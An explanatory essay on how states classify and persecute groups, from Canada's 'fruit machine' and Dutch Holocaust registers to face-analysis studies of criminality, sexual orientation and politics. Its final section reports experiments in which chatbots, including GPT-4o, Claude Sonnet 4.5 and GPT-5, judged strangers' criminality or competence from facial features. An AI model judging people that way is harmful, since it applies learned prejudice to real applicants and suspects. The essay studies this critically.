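During the Cold War, the Canadian government removed gay men and lesbians from public service on the grounds that foreign spies could blackmail them. The LGBT Purge Fund's *Historical Document Highlights*, a guide to government files released under a legal settlement, lists a December 1960 memo in which officials noted that they had found no case of homosexual betrayal or successful blackmail. They intended to keep this finding from the public.

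In September 1960 the head of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) suggested that experts might devise tests to help select people for posts vulnerable to blackmail. The government gave the work to F. R. Wake, a psychologist at Carleton University in Ottawa, according to *The Fruit Machine* (Close, 1980), a secret memo that reconstructs the project. The project's nickname, the "fruit machine", came from a slang word for gay men.

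Wake's *Report on Special Project*, which he submitted in 1962, said that homosexuals varied as much in personality as anyone else and probably had nothing in common except their choice of partner. No test or set of tests had yet detected a high percentage of them. Wake still thought several methods were promising, including a bag of crystals that changed colour as a person's palm sweated, and a word list with "covering" words to disguise its purpose. One female subject had responded to "pet" with "boy" instead of the usual "cat" or "dog".

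Wake was especially hopeful about a pupil test by Eckhard Hess and James Polt of the University of Chicago. The subject looked into a box at a grey slide with five numbered dots, followed the numbers and then saw a picture for ten seconds while a camera photographed the pupil twenty times. On average, the women's pupils widened at pictures of a mother with her child and a Greek athlete, and narrowed at a near-nude woman from *Playboy*. The men's did roughly the reverse. A student of Hess told Wake that he had used the apparatus to distinguish gay from heterosexual students, though he had to combine the results for all the pictures. Subjects could not control the response and did not need to know what the test was for, which made it attractive for much the same reasons as later claims that AI can detect sexual orientation.

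The science behind the pupil test was unsound. Blair (1972) reports that Hess based his claim that the test was diagnostically reliable on ten heterosexual and five homosexual men, and one of the five also responded to pictures of women. Another team repeated the procedure, found no significant difference by sexual orientation, and concluded that pupil size varies too much on its own. Pupils also react to light, so a brighter picture can shrink them whatever it shows.

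Even a much better test would have flagged more men who were not gay than men who were. Wake cited the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey's estimate that 4 per cent of American men were exclusively homosexual. Suppose a test correctly classified 90 per cent of gay men and 90 per cent of other men. Among 1,000 male applicants, it would flag 36 of the 40 gay men and 96 of the other 960. Its precision, the share of flagged men who were gay, would be 27 per cent.

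The laboratory never got close to such a test. According to the National Defence Medical Centre's *Report on a Special Project* (1964), in February 1964 it was still waiting for equipment and had only given paper tests to 64 "normal" subjects. Finding gay subjects was harder. The RCMP (1963) wrote that it was approaching gay men it knew of in the area but could not fully meet Wake's request, and that it had no contacts among lesbians. Men the armed forces had already dismissed were another source. Like Charles Goring's convicts, the men known to the authorities had been caught, and they may have differed from men who had stayed hidden.

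The project was still going in May 1969, later than Close believed (he thought it had petered out in the mid-1960s for lack of subjects) and later than the 1967 end date given by the Canadian Museum for Human Rights. That month J. C. Lawless, the naval officer who worked on it full-time, defended it against a critical review by the psychologist Dalbir Bindra. In his letter, the National Defence Medical Centre's *Critique of Evaluation Report of Special Project* (1969), Lawless claimed success with the pupil measurements but admitted that staff had to make them all by hand. At Hess and Polt's rate, five pictures produced 100 frames per person. Bindra had suggested that asking applicants might work as well. Lawless called this "incredibly naive", because people would still be afraid to admit it.

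### Files and interrogation

Close found no evidence that the machine ever got beyond the experimental stage, and the purge went ahead without it. EBSCO's *Canadian Government Antigay Campaign Is Revealed* (2022) reports that the campaign targeted nearly 9,000 people in the 1950s and 1960s and that hundreds lost their jobs. In 1960, the RCMP's instructions for interviewing gay men ruled out lawyers and advance warning. By July 1973, about four years after Lawless wrote his defence and Parliament decriminalised sex between consenting men in private, the RCMP had 36,000 to 37,000 cards on homosexuals. The armed forces kept their policy of investigating and discharging gay and lesbian members until 1992, as Poulin and Gouliquer note in *Released Canadian Military Members and their Partners*.

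Interrogation could be ruthless. John Watkins, a former ambassador to Moscow, died of a heart attack in October 1964 during one of the longest series of RCMP interrogations of the period. The officers knew he had a weak heart and kept a doctor on call, and after he died they covered up the force's involvement.

Wake had seen that the polygraph, or lie detector, could help an interrogator without being accurate. He described how security agencies used it to record changes in an applicant's pulse, breathing and skin resistance while an operator asked about 17 yes-or-no questions, including whether the applicant had ever had a homosexual experience. If the pen jumped, the applicant had to explain why. Someone brought up to be horrified by homosexuality might react as strongly as someone hiding a homosexual experience. Operators admitted to Wake that they could often have done as well with a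 blank record, because people gave themselves away by hesitating and fidgeting. One of the machine's advantages, in Wake's view, was that it placed "the onus of proof" on the applicant.

### The six questions

| Question | Nazi Germany | South Africa | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the category? | Decrees defined who was a Jew; Ritter's unit and the police decided who was a "Gypsy". | Parliament, in terms that left classifiers to choose the evidence. | Security officials, with the RCMP deciding whom to investigate. |
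| Did records name and locate people? | Yes, through ancestry papers, family trees and police registers. | Yes, through the population register and identity cards. | Yes, through the RCMP's files. |
| Who could obtain them? | The Genealogical Office, Ritter's unit and the police. | The census director and other officials; police could demand Africans' passbooks. | The RCMP, which also received information from the military. |
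| What legal consequences followed? | Loss of posts and rights, then deportation. | Limits on homes, schools, work, marriage and voting. | Dismissal or refusal of employment. |
| Could people appeal or leave? | Some could dispute their paternity; Roma and Sinti had almost no recourse. | Yes, through boards and courts, but the burden of proof grew heavier. | There was little recourse; an opposition leader was calling for a right of appeal in 1963. |
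| What emergency lifted the limits? | The regime had removed most limits before the war. | None. The Act lasted until 1991. | The Cold War, for more than three decades. |

When a test was invalid, officials in these states switched to another proxy and the persecution continued. German anthropologists examined faces when certificates were in dispute, and South African classifiers could consider a person's hair, then their friends, then their grandparents. Canadian investigators kept using informers and confessions while laboratory researchers had trouble with their camera. Guards at Rwandan roadblocks looked at a person's nose when they distrusted the identity card.

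They could do this because the person under suspicion usually had to supply the proof. A German who could not find a baptismal certificate was in trouble even though the official had proved nothing. So was a Coloured man who could not prove his parentage, or an applicant who could not explain a jump of the pen. Exposing a bad test helped most where someone independent could overrule the official, as South African judges did until Parliament changed the rules.

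In Canada, a pupil-response test that worked could have done more harm than one that didn't. It would have spared some heterosexuals from suspicion, but it would also have exposed many gay men and lesbians who kept their jobs only as long as investigators could not discover their orientation.

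## What comparisons between countries and places show

The case histories all come from states that went on to confine, dismiss, deport or kill people they had classified. To see what the records contributed, researchers have compared countries under the same occupier, towns with the same register, and censuses from around the world.

### The Netherlands, Belgium and France

About 73 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Germany occupied all three countries, and antisemitism had been comparatively weak in the Netherlands, so historians have looked for other explanations for the higher Dutch death rate.

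Many have pointed to the population register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reviews the debate. The historian Johan Blom gave most weight to the Dutch bureaucracy, which had registered almost everybody and issued identity cards that were hard to forge. Belgium and France had less efficient systems. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone in the Netherlands with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and 160,820 people did. As far as historians know, hardly anyone refused. The security police also made municipalities send them lists of Jewish residents in 1941, and again in the months before the deportations of July 1942.

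The three countries also differed in other ways. Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian administration in which the SS and the Nazi Party were strong, while Belgium and France had military administrations that were less willing to take part in persecution. Dutch Jews had no large forests to hide in and no friendly border to cross. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller argue that heavy pressure in Belgium frightened many Jews into hiding by the autumn of 1942. In the Netherlands, the occupiers relied more on deception and temporary exemptions, which encouraged people to wait. The Vichy government cooperated in persecuting Jewish immigrants but resisted the persecution of Jews born in France. With only three countries and so many possible explanations, we cannot tell from the death rates alone how much the register mattered.

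Croes's figures cast doubt on Seltzer and Anderson's view that refugees in the Netherlands survived more often because they had avoided registration. About 14,500 German Jews and 7,300 Jews of other foreign nationalities did register, and outside Amsterdam the German Jews survived no more often than Dutch Jews. They survived more often in Amsterdam, but German Jews held key posts on the Jewish Council there and could delay the deportation of others. But the figures cover only people who registered, so they do not show what happened to the few who did not.

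### Dutch towns with the same register

Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes compared survival rates within the Netherlands, covering 126,619 people in 306 municipalities. They used a computer to match the lists that municipalities had compiled for the occupiers with a memorial book of the dead. A wrong birth date in either source could make a dead person look like a survivor, but the overall survival rate was 29.6 per cent, only 2.5 percentage points above the best national estimate.

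Jewish survival rates varied widely within the Netherlands. In Enschede, 52 per cent of the 1,264 Jewish residents survived, while in Winschoten only 12 per cent of 430 did. The rate was 25 per cent in Amsterdam and 64 per cent in Tilburg. Officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere in the country, so registration cannot explain these differences.

Croes and Tammes compared Jewish survival in the 47 Dutch municipalities with at least 100 Jewish residents. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German. More survived where a larger share of the population was Catholic and where more Jews had converted to Christianity. Croes thinks the converts also helped other Jews, because they knew Christians who could hide them. Neither a pro-German mayor nor the local vote for the Dutch Nazi party made a significant difference.

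A register that was the same in every town cannot explain why survival differed between Enschede and Winschoten, but it could still have lowered survival in both. Croes therefore goes too far in concluding that near-complete registration cannot be the reason for the low national survival rate. The local figures do show that registration did not make death certain. Belgium had similar local contrasts without a register of the Dutch kind. In Brussels 63 per cent of Jews survived, but in Antwerp only 35 per cent did, well below the rate in Enschede.

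Croes's own explanation is the ferocious hunt for people in hiding. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them, or 43 per cent. In Belgium about 30,000 hid and the police caught at most 8,240, or 27 per cent. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis in Amsterdam, the Henneicke Column, seized about 8,370 Jews for bounties, though not all of them were in hiding. In Limburg, in the far south, the police caught about 10 per cent of those in hiding, roughly a third of the Amsterdam rate, according to *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014), by the Jewish news agency JTA. JTA counts 2,200 survivors in Limburg, where only 1,441 Jews had registered, so many must have come from elsewhere to hide.

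The hunt for Jews in hiding can explain only a small part of the gap in survival between the Netherlands and Belgium. If the Dutch police had caught people in hiding at the Belgian rate, about 4,300 more would have lived, raising the Dutch survival rate from 27 to about 30 per cent. Most of the gap arose earlier, because nearly half of the Jews in Belgium went into hiding and only about a fifth of those in the Netherlands did. Even if several thousand more hid in the Netherlands, as Croes suspects, the difference remains large.

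The register could have contributed to that contrast, because people in hiding often needed false papers and the Dutch card was hard to forge. But if Griffioen and Zeller are right, many Belgian Jews hid because the raids had frightened them, which had nothing to do with forgery. The register probably raised the Dutch death rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Counting groups and later wars

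In *The Institutional Origins of Ethnic Violence*, the political scientists Lieberman and Singh (2012) argue that when a state uses the same ethnic categories consistently in at least two of its institutions, such as the census and the school system, people increasingly see events in terms of "us" and "them". They borrow the example of a football fan whose reaction to being bumped depends on which team the other person supports. They applied the theory to the 11 countries of mainland southern Africa, four of which had ethnic civil wars between 1945 and 2005, but acknowledged that so few cases could not show whether the theory held elsewhere.

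Lieberman and Singh followed this with a worldwide study, *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict* (World Politics, 2017). According to its abstract, they classified more than 1,000 census questionnaires from over 150 countries. Countries that counted people by group, for example by ethnicity, race or religion, had more ethnic conflict of several kinds, including civil war.

The researchers examined each country in each year from 1946 to 2005, recording whether an ethnic war began and whether the country had been counting groups the year before. After adjusting for income, population, terrain, colonial history, earlier ethnic wars and other factors, they found that the odds of a new war were about two to three times as high in countries that counted groups. Such wars were rare, beginning in only 1.6 per cent of country-years. That would mean roughly 8 new wars per 1,000 country-years without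 counting and 19 with it.

It is hard to know whether the counting or the hostility came first. A government has more reason to count groups that are already competing, so the census may be a symptom of the tension rather than a cause. Lieberman and Singh call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. They re-ran their analyses of conflict with various measures of each country's diversity, and the association held. But these measures do not capture how well groups get on, and two countries with the same mix of people can have very different histories.

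Comparing a country with itself before and after it began counting would be a better test, because the country's permanent features cancel out. Lieberman and Singh made such a comparison for a related outcome, the number of ethnic groups that matter in politics. They found an association only when they excluded Russia, the Soviet Union and China, which have far more such groups than anywhere else, and they consider that result more reliable.

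*The colonial origins of ethnic warfare* (Lange, Jeong and Amasyali, 2021) separates counting people by group from discriminating between groups. It covers 50 former British and French colonies, where 63 ethnic wars began between 1946 and 2010. The number of kinds of group the colonial census recorded was not clearly related to war. But where the colonial power had given only some communities special representation in the legislature, such as reserved seats, the odds of war were 2.8 to 4.6 times as high. The difference was greatest just after independence. Lange and his colleagues think that favoured communities fought to keep their advantages and the others resented them. Their companion study of the British Empire, *Communalizing Colonial Policies and Postcolonial Ethnic Warfare* (Lange, Amasyali and Jeong, 2021), also linked war with unequal representation in the security forces.

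The study of 50 colonies included only 63 wars, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of counting. It also looked only at colonial censuses, while Lieberman and Singh included censuses held after independence. Still, colonies that recorded more kinds of group were more likely to favour some groups in the legislature, so part of the apparent effect of counting may be an effect of discrimination.

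Political stability may also matter. In *Hear nothing, see nothing, say nothing*, Strand and Urdal (2014) found that publishing census data on group identity was associated with a lower risk of armed conflict in countries with stable institutions and a higher risk in countries with unstable ones.

All these studies measure armed conflict between at least two sides, not persecution by a state. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) comes closer. It compares 126 internal wars and regime collapses, 35 of which led to genocide or to politicide, the mass killing of people for their political opposition. Six factors, including autocratic government and earlier mass killings, distinguished the 35 from the rest with 74 per cent accuracy. None of the six concerns population records, so the model cannot show whether records matter.

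### Labels on identity cards

Jim Fussell, who worked for Prevent Genocide International, surveyed the group labels on identity cards in *Group Classification on National ID Cards as a Factor in Genocide and Ethnic Cleansing* (2001). He thought the labels made killing easier but did not cause it. *Intolerably Inferior Identity*, an essay on race in Rwanda, quotes his view that the Belgian cards deepened a "rigid racial concept of group identity where it had not previously existed". The archives suggest the system was less rigid, since Rwandans went on changing their labels for decades.

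Fussell's evidence helps explain how killers use identity cards, but not how often a label leads to killing. Estimating that would also require counting the countries that print such labels and remain peaceful. Singapore records race on its identity cards and uses it to set quotas in public housing, and no mass persecution has followed. Rwandan identity papers had carried ethnic labels for more than sixty years by 1994, so the labels cannot explain why the genocide began that April.

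According to *Rwandan Identification Cards*, by the Center for Holocaust and Genocide Studies at Ramapo College, identification cards like Rwanda's do not automatically lead to genocide, but they can lead people to expect sharp divisions and to react violently when someone does not fit. Having no label was not safe either, since militias at Rwandan roadblocks also killed people who had no documents, according to Fortify Rights' *New report links Myanmar genocide with Holocaust, Rwanda*.

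### Killing without registers, and registers without killing

Some governments have killed on a vast scale without an ethnic register. In October 1904 General Lothar von Trotha announced that his troops would shoot any Herero man found within the borders of German South West Africa, now Namibia. Because he was making war on a whole people, he did not need their names. The colony made metal pass tags compulsory for Africans in 1907, after most of the killing.

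In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities in April 1975 and treated the people they expelled as suspect "new people". Villagers could recognise them because they had just arrived. Seltzer and Anderson note that perpetrators have sometimes targeted groups as broad as city dwellers, people with advanced education or even everyone who could read. Deleting ethnicity from an agency's files would not have protected these victims.

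Soldiers can also choose victims by place, which does not require a register of inhabitants. In the same issue of World Politics as the census study, Yuri Zhukov compared areas of German-occupied Belarus. The Germans took reprisals against civilians when Soviet partisans attacked German personnel, but they burned fewer houses and killed fewer people where the partisans concentrated on disrupting supply lines.

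In Myanmar, the state persecuted the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, partly by refusing to recognise them. It left them off the official list of groups, but officials still knew who they were. Brinham (2025) describes how the state used the 1982 citizenship law and later identity schemes to deny that they belonged to the national community. The government offered them a National Verification Card, a document for people who have to apply for citizenship, when many Rohingya considered themselves citizens already. Brinham quotes a survivor who believed that the violence against them was "only for one thing", this card. Before the 2014 census, officials cancelled a pilot in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, because they feared violence. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reports that a local boycott of the census then turned into attacks on international aid agencies.

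Classification without persecution is much more common. In Lieberman and Singh's data, countries recorded some form of ethnic identity in their censuses in 74 per cent of country-years, and no ethnic war began in the great majority of those years. Even the Dutch register, which recorded religion, did not lead to persecution before the invasion.

Members of minorities often want governments to collect ethnic data. In the United States and Britain, according to Seltzer and Anderson, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of keeping ethnic questions or making them more detailed. Governments use the answers to plan programmes that make up for past discrimination, and counting a group also recognises it as part of the nation. The Hutu intellectuals of 1957 wanted to keep Rwanda's labels for a similar reason. Later governments used those labels to restrict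 opportunities for Tutsi, which shows that data collected for a good reason can still be misused.

### Scott's four elements

The best-known general theory comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he asked why governments' grand plans for improving society, such as Soviet collectivisation, had ended in disaster. He thought the worst disasters combined four elements:

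1. The state makes people and land easier to record and control, for instance with maps, fixed surnames and registers. Scott calls this legibility.
2. Its leaders believe they can redesign society scientifically, an outlook he calls high modernism.
3. An authoritarian government is willing and able to force the plan on people.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

One of Scott's examples is a map that Amsterdam's statistical office made in May 1941, on which each dot stood for ten Jews. Scott pointed out that the same knowledge could have helped someone feed those people. Legibility lets a state act on a group, but what the state does depends on the other elements.

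This fits the evidence that many states keep registers and few use them for persecution. The other three elements fit less well. Elected governments put nomads under house arrest in the French Third Republic, interned Japanese Americans in the United States, and dismissed gay civil servants in Canada. High modernism is a much better description of Robert Ritter, who believed he had found a hereditary tendency to crime in family trees, than of the South African officials who judged race by common sense. The Dutch towns give some support to the element about civil society, since Jews survived more often where converts linked them to Christian families. But Scott was explaining failed plans to improve society, and a government that wants to get rid of a group may have no such aim.

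### Why the data officials helped

Scott wrote mainly about the people who make plans. Seltzer and Anderson studied the officials who ran the data systems, including Richard Korherr, Heinrich Himmler's statistician, and attribute their actions more to career interests and professional zeal than to ideology. They compare these officials with German medical scientists who did not fully believe in Nazi racism but taught antisemitic "racial hygiene" because they welcomed the chance to turn their research into policy.

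Francis Walker, who ran the US censuses of 1870 and 1880, saw no conflict between counting Native Americans and excluding them from the rest of the country. He also became commissioner of Indian affairs before his staff had finished compiling the 1870 results. He argued that the census should count all Native Americans, since it "counts even the cattle and the horses". But he believed white settlers belonged to a "higher race", and he proposed confining Native Americans to one or two "grand reservations" west of the Mississippi.

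The finding about zeal rests on a small group of men, all of whom helped or offered to help. Officials who refused may have been just as ambitious, so without studying them we cannot tell whether ambition made the difference. The finding is still a useful warning that a government can build its lists without committed racists, by offering good statisticians interesting problems and larger budgets.

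In the Dutch towns, survival was linked to the share of pro-German policemen but not to the mayor's politics. Political sympathy seems to have mattered more among the people who made the arrests than among mayors.

### How well the evidence supports each condition

A condition can make a government more likely to persecute a group, or it can help a government carry out persecution it has already decided on. The table rates the evidence for each effect separately. "Strong" means several independent cases support the effect and the comparisons do not contradict it.

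| Condition | Makes persecution likelier | Makes it faster or more complete |
|---|---|---|
| The state defines the category | Weak for counting alone; moderate where the state also favours some groups. | Moderate. A clear rule is easy to apply, but a vague one can catch more people. |
| Records name and locate people | Weak. Many states keep such records without persecuting anyone. | Strong for finding scattered people, though the size of the effect is unknown. |
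| Police or soldiers can obtain the records | Untested. | Moderate, from case histories alone. |
| The law treats members differently | Moderate, mostly from studies of civil war. | Moderate. Badges, passes and house arrest make people easier to find. |
| People cannot appeal or leave the category | Untested. | Moderate. Courts and changed papers saved some individuals. |
| An emergency lifts the limits | Strong for mass internment and killing; weak for long-term restrictions. | Moderate. Officials can skip hearings and break promises of secrecy. |

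The rating for emergencies depends on the kind of persecution. The internment of nomads and Japanese Americans and the genocide in Rwanda all followed the outbreak of war or an invasion. But India and South Africa restricted millions of people for decades without such an emergency. An emergency is also far from sufficient, since 91 of the 126 crises Harff studied did not lead to genocide or politicide.

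Named records receive very different ratings in the two columns because a register gives a government little reason to persecute anyone but can save the police months of searching once they have orders. A register helps the police most where victims live among other people and look like them, as in Amsterdam, and least where everyone already knows who the victims are, as in many of the Jewish towns of eastern Europe.

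The six questions leave out whether the people sent to make arrests are willing to do it, a condition that the Dutch evidence supports. In the province of Utrecht, a special group of Dutch detectives was mainly responsible for finding hidden Jews, and the Germans supervised them only loosely. The detectives had the same registration system as their colleagues in Amsterdam, but Croes reports that they let many Jews go, sometimes for money and sometimes for nothing, and that 51 per cent of the province's Jews survived.

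## Experiments that infer traits from faces

Police have usually needed informers or confessions to find people with a trait that is not recorded in any register. Since 2016, several research teams have reported that software can estimate such traits from an ordinary photograph. How useful this would be to a government depends on what the software responds to in the picture and how many of the people it flags have the trait.

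### Criminality from identity photos

*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints one of the first such experiments with replies to its critics. Wu and Zhang collected identity photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars, and labelled 730 of them as criminals. The authorities had published 330 of those 730 photos to find wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence. The photos of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the internet.

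The researchers cropped each photo to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They trained four kinds of model on nine-tenths of the photos, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every photo had been used for testing. The best model, a neural network, classified 89.5 per cent of the photos correctly. On average, the men labelled as criminals had a more curved upper lip, eyes slightly closer together, and a smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

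Some critics suspected that the model had only learned to detect smiles. A faint smile widens the mouth and flattens the upper lip, which could account for two of the three differences. Most of the non-criminals' photos came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, where people have a reason to look friendly, while the criminals' photos were government-issued portraits. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for obvious expressions, though not for faint ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look, but a model could learn to detect that too. Wu and Zhang also had no information on the men's social class, and they thought controlling for it would lower the accuracy.

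As a check, the researchers gave the same photos random labels, and the models then did no better than a coin toss. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the photos. But shuffling the labels also breaks the link between a photo's label and which of the two sources it came from, so the check cannot rule out that the models had learned to tell the sources apart.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily a classifier can seem to detect criminality when it is detecting differences between photo collections. They were responding partly to a since-retracted study by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall that had reported 97 per cent accuracy. All the "criminals" in that study came from a single collection of printed police mugshots, digitised with one model of camera. The "non-criminals" came from five other collections of photos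 taken directly of living people. Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the same kind of mugshots from another public collection of faces, and it was right 96 per cent of the time. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, whose subjects had probably committed few crimes or none, and it labelled 63 per cent of them as criminals.

They suggested that journals should reject any study of this kind in which each label comes from a different source. A fairer experiment might use identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record.

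Even with better photos, it would be unclear what the label "criminal" means. A mugshot records an arrest, and the person may be innocent. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five portraits of one man, taken before he thinks of committing a crime, while he is planning it, after he has done it, in prison and after his release. Anyone who labels all five "criminal" has to believe, like Lombroso, that criminals are born, while anyone who labels only the later ones has to believe that planning a crime, or being convicted of it, changes a man's face. Wu and Zhang later wrote that treating convictions as the truth about criminality had been "a serious oversight".

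In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov placed two such studies in the history of scientific racism and explained why they considered the models deeply flawed. A weak link between faces and convictions may still exist. In a Cornell University study, people shown photos from a single source picked out convicts slightly more often than chance. But those convicts, like Charles Goring's short and light ones, may have differed from other people partly because of how the courts selected them. Judges see defendants' faces, and psychologists have found that looks influence sentencing, so the result does not show that criminals look different.

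### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

The most disputed study in this field appeared in 2018. Kosinski and Wang describe its method in *Author Note*, a defence of the study that they last updated in 2022. They used more than 35,000 photos of white Americans from a dating website and labelled each one gay or straight based on what the user had stated. An existing face recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, which such networks use to recognise the same person in another picture. Kosinski and Wang then trained a model to estimate sexual orientation from those numbers.

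When shown one photo each of a gay man and a straight man, the model gave the gay man the higher score 81 per cent of the time. With five photos of each person, the figure was 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Human judges did little better than guessing.

A network built to recognise individuals should be largely unaffected by things that change from one picture to the next, such as lighting. Kosinski and Wang also removed the backgrounds and got similar results with Facebook photos. But the faces the model scored as most likely to be gay or straight differed in grooming as well as shape. The gay men had less facial hair, the lesbians wore less eye make-up, and heterosexual men and lesbians were more likely to wear baseball caps. The researchers accept that grooming contributed, but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because the outline of the face alone gave over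 70 per cent accuracy for men and over 60 per cent for women. They also say that the differences in shape fit a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But an outline is weak evidence about bone structure, because a beard, weight gain or a tilted camera can change it.

Two independent studies have replicated the basic result. In 2019 John Leuner tested about 21,000 new photos from dating sites and reached 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women. His models' predictions stayed much the same when a person changed their glasses, make-up or facial hair, which counts against the simplest version of the grooming objection. But a model he trained on photos so blurred that little more than colour and brightness remained still reached 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women. In 2022 Dawei Wang, who carried out the other replication, argued that people can reveal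 their orientation through how they present themselves in the photos they post. So there is good evidence that dating photos contain information about sexual orientation, but much weaker evidence that this information comes from the shape of the skull.

Kosinski and Wang point out that a model that relies on grooming still threatens privacy, because people choose many habits of dress and style without thinking. But everyone whose photo trained the model had declared their orientation to meet a partner, and someone who is hiding it may deliberately avoid the styles the model has learned. The study did not test the model on such people, although they are the ones a hostile government would need software to find. Canada's security researchers had a similar problem in the 1960s, when most of the gay men they could recruit were already known to the police.

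### Political views with and without grooming

Kosinski next studied politics. Genetic Literacy Project's *Do you have a conservative face?* (2022) reports that software in his 2021 study judged people's political orientation correctly 68 per cent of the time, even after he controlled for demographic differences. The photos came from Facebook and a dating site and showed more than a million people who had stated their political views. The test again paired a liberal with a conservative, so guessing would have been right half the time.

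In 2024 Kosinski and two colleagues photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery, to remove most of the choices people make about how they look in a photograph. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, the software's estimates of political views had a correlation of 0.22 with the participants' answers to a political questionnaire, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their views. The correlation for human raters was 0.21.

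The two studies used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable. But the software had almost no advantage over people once everyone had the same pose and expression. The 2024 result is better evidence than the earlier ones that faces themselves carry some information about politics, though it also suggests that they carry only a little.

### From pairs to populations

The 81 and 91 per cent in the study of sexual orientation are AUCs (short for "area under the curve"). An AUC is the chance that the model scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it. It is not the share of people the software would classify correctly, though it is easy to mistake for that. An official scanning a crowd doesn't have pairs known to contain one person of each kind, and would have to classify each person by whether their score passed a threshold.

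If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUC of 81 per cent can classify about 73 per cent of each group correctly, and a model with an AUC of 91 per cent can classify about 83 per cent correctly.

Suppose a government tests a million people, 3 per cent of whom have a trait, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time both for people who have the trait and for people who do not. It flags 24,000 of the 30,000 people who have the trait. It also flags a fifth of the 970,000 people who do not, or 194,000. Only 11 per cent of the people it flags have the trait. The share is this low because people without the trait outnumber those with it by more than thirty to one.

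The government could raise the threshold. The table shows the result for the same model, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for 80% of each group | 24,000 | 194,000 | 6,000 | 11% |
| Flags 1% of people without the trait | 7,800 | 9,700 | 22,200 | 45% |
| Flags 0.1% of people without the trait | 2,400 | 970 | 27,600 | 71% |

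A government could use the highest threshold to punish a few people as a warning to others. To keep everyone with the trait out of the civil service, it would need the lowest threshold, and would exclude about eight people without the trait for every one with it.

Kosinski and Wang give a similar example using their own model with five photos per man. They imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay, as would 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. Critics observed that calling every man straight would be right 93 per cent of the time. Labelling only the top 30 as gay would be right for about 95 per cent of the men and would identify 23 of the 70 gay men, while calling every man straight would identify none.

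Wu and Zhang, who opposed any practical use of their model, used the same kind of arithmetic to calm their critics. They took China's crime rate as 0.36 per cent and assumed that the model would flag 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men. A man it flagged would then have only a 4.39 per cent chance of being a criminal. But this low precision is reassuring only if officials treat a flag as very weak evidence. If they make flagged people explain the result, as applicants in Canada had to explain a jump of the polygraph's pen, low precision means that more people have to clear their names.

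### Chatbots that judge strangers

The researchers in these studies had to train a model for each trait, but general-purpose chatbots that accept pictures will now judge a stranger's face without special training. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that chatbots use faces to judge whether someone is competent or likely to commit crimes. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) describes the experiments behind that report.

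Lehr and colleagues used computer-generated faces from earlier psychological research. Psychologists had asked people to rate many faces, worked out which features made a face look trustworthy or competent, and altered other faces to have more or less of those features. The researchers then showed OpenAI's GPT-4o two versions of the same face and made it choose between them. In one experiment they asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. Over 540 trials, the model chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69 per cent of the time. The rate was 91 per cent when the two faces differed most and close to chance when they differed least.

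The people in the pictures do not exist, so no answer could be correct. The experiment measured how closely the model's choices matched human first impressions, which psychologists have found to be very poor evidence of character. The design also made the model look more likely to accuse people than it might be in ordinary use, because the researchers tested a larger set of questions, dropped those GPT-4o would not answer, and required it to pick one face for the rest.

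The researchers put the crime questions only to GPT-4o. They asked three newer models which person looked more competent, and which they would choose as a university president, as a start-up founder to invest in, or as manager of a retirement fund. For these three decisions, GPT-4o chose the more competent-looking face 75 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview 87 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 89 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 97 per cent. A model with only a slight preference for one face could still choose consistently and so have a high figure.

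Consistency can still do harm. Lehr and colleagues estimated that people would choose the expected face as more competent about 63 per cent of the time, and that GPT-4o would do so 88 per cent of the time. When employers disagree about a face, an applicant rejected by one can try another, but if they all use the same model, it could reject the same person everywhere.

*StylisticBias* (2026) tested six models on 500 generated faces, each with 50 variations that each changed one visible attribute. A few visual cues accounted for most of the bias in the models' social judgements. Larger models reacted to the same cues as smaller ones, but less strongly. This does not contradict the finding about GPT-5, because a newer model is not necessarily larger and the two studies asked different questions. In 2016 Wu and Zhang wrote that a computer has "no biases whatsoever" from past experience. Both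 sets of experiments are evidence against that claim, because the models seem to have learned people's prejudices from their training data.

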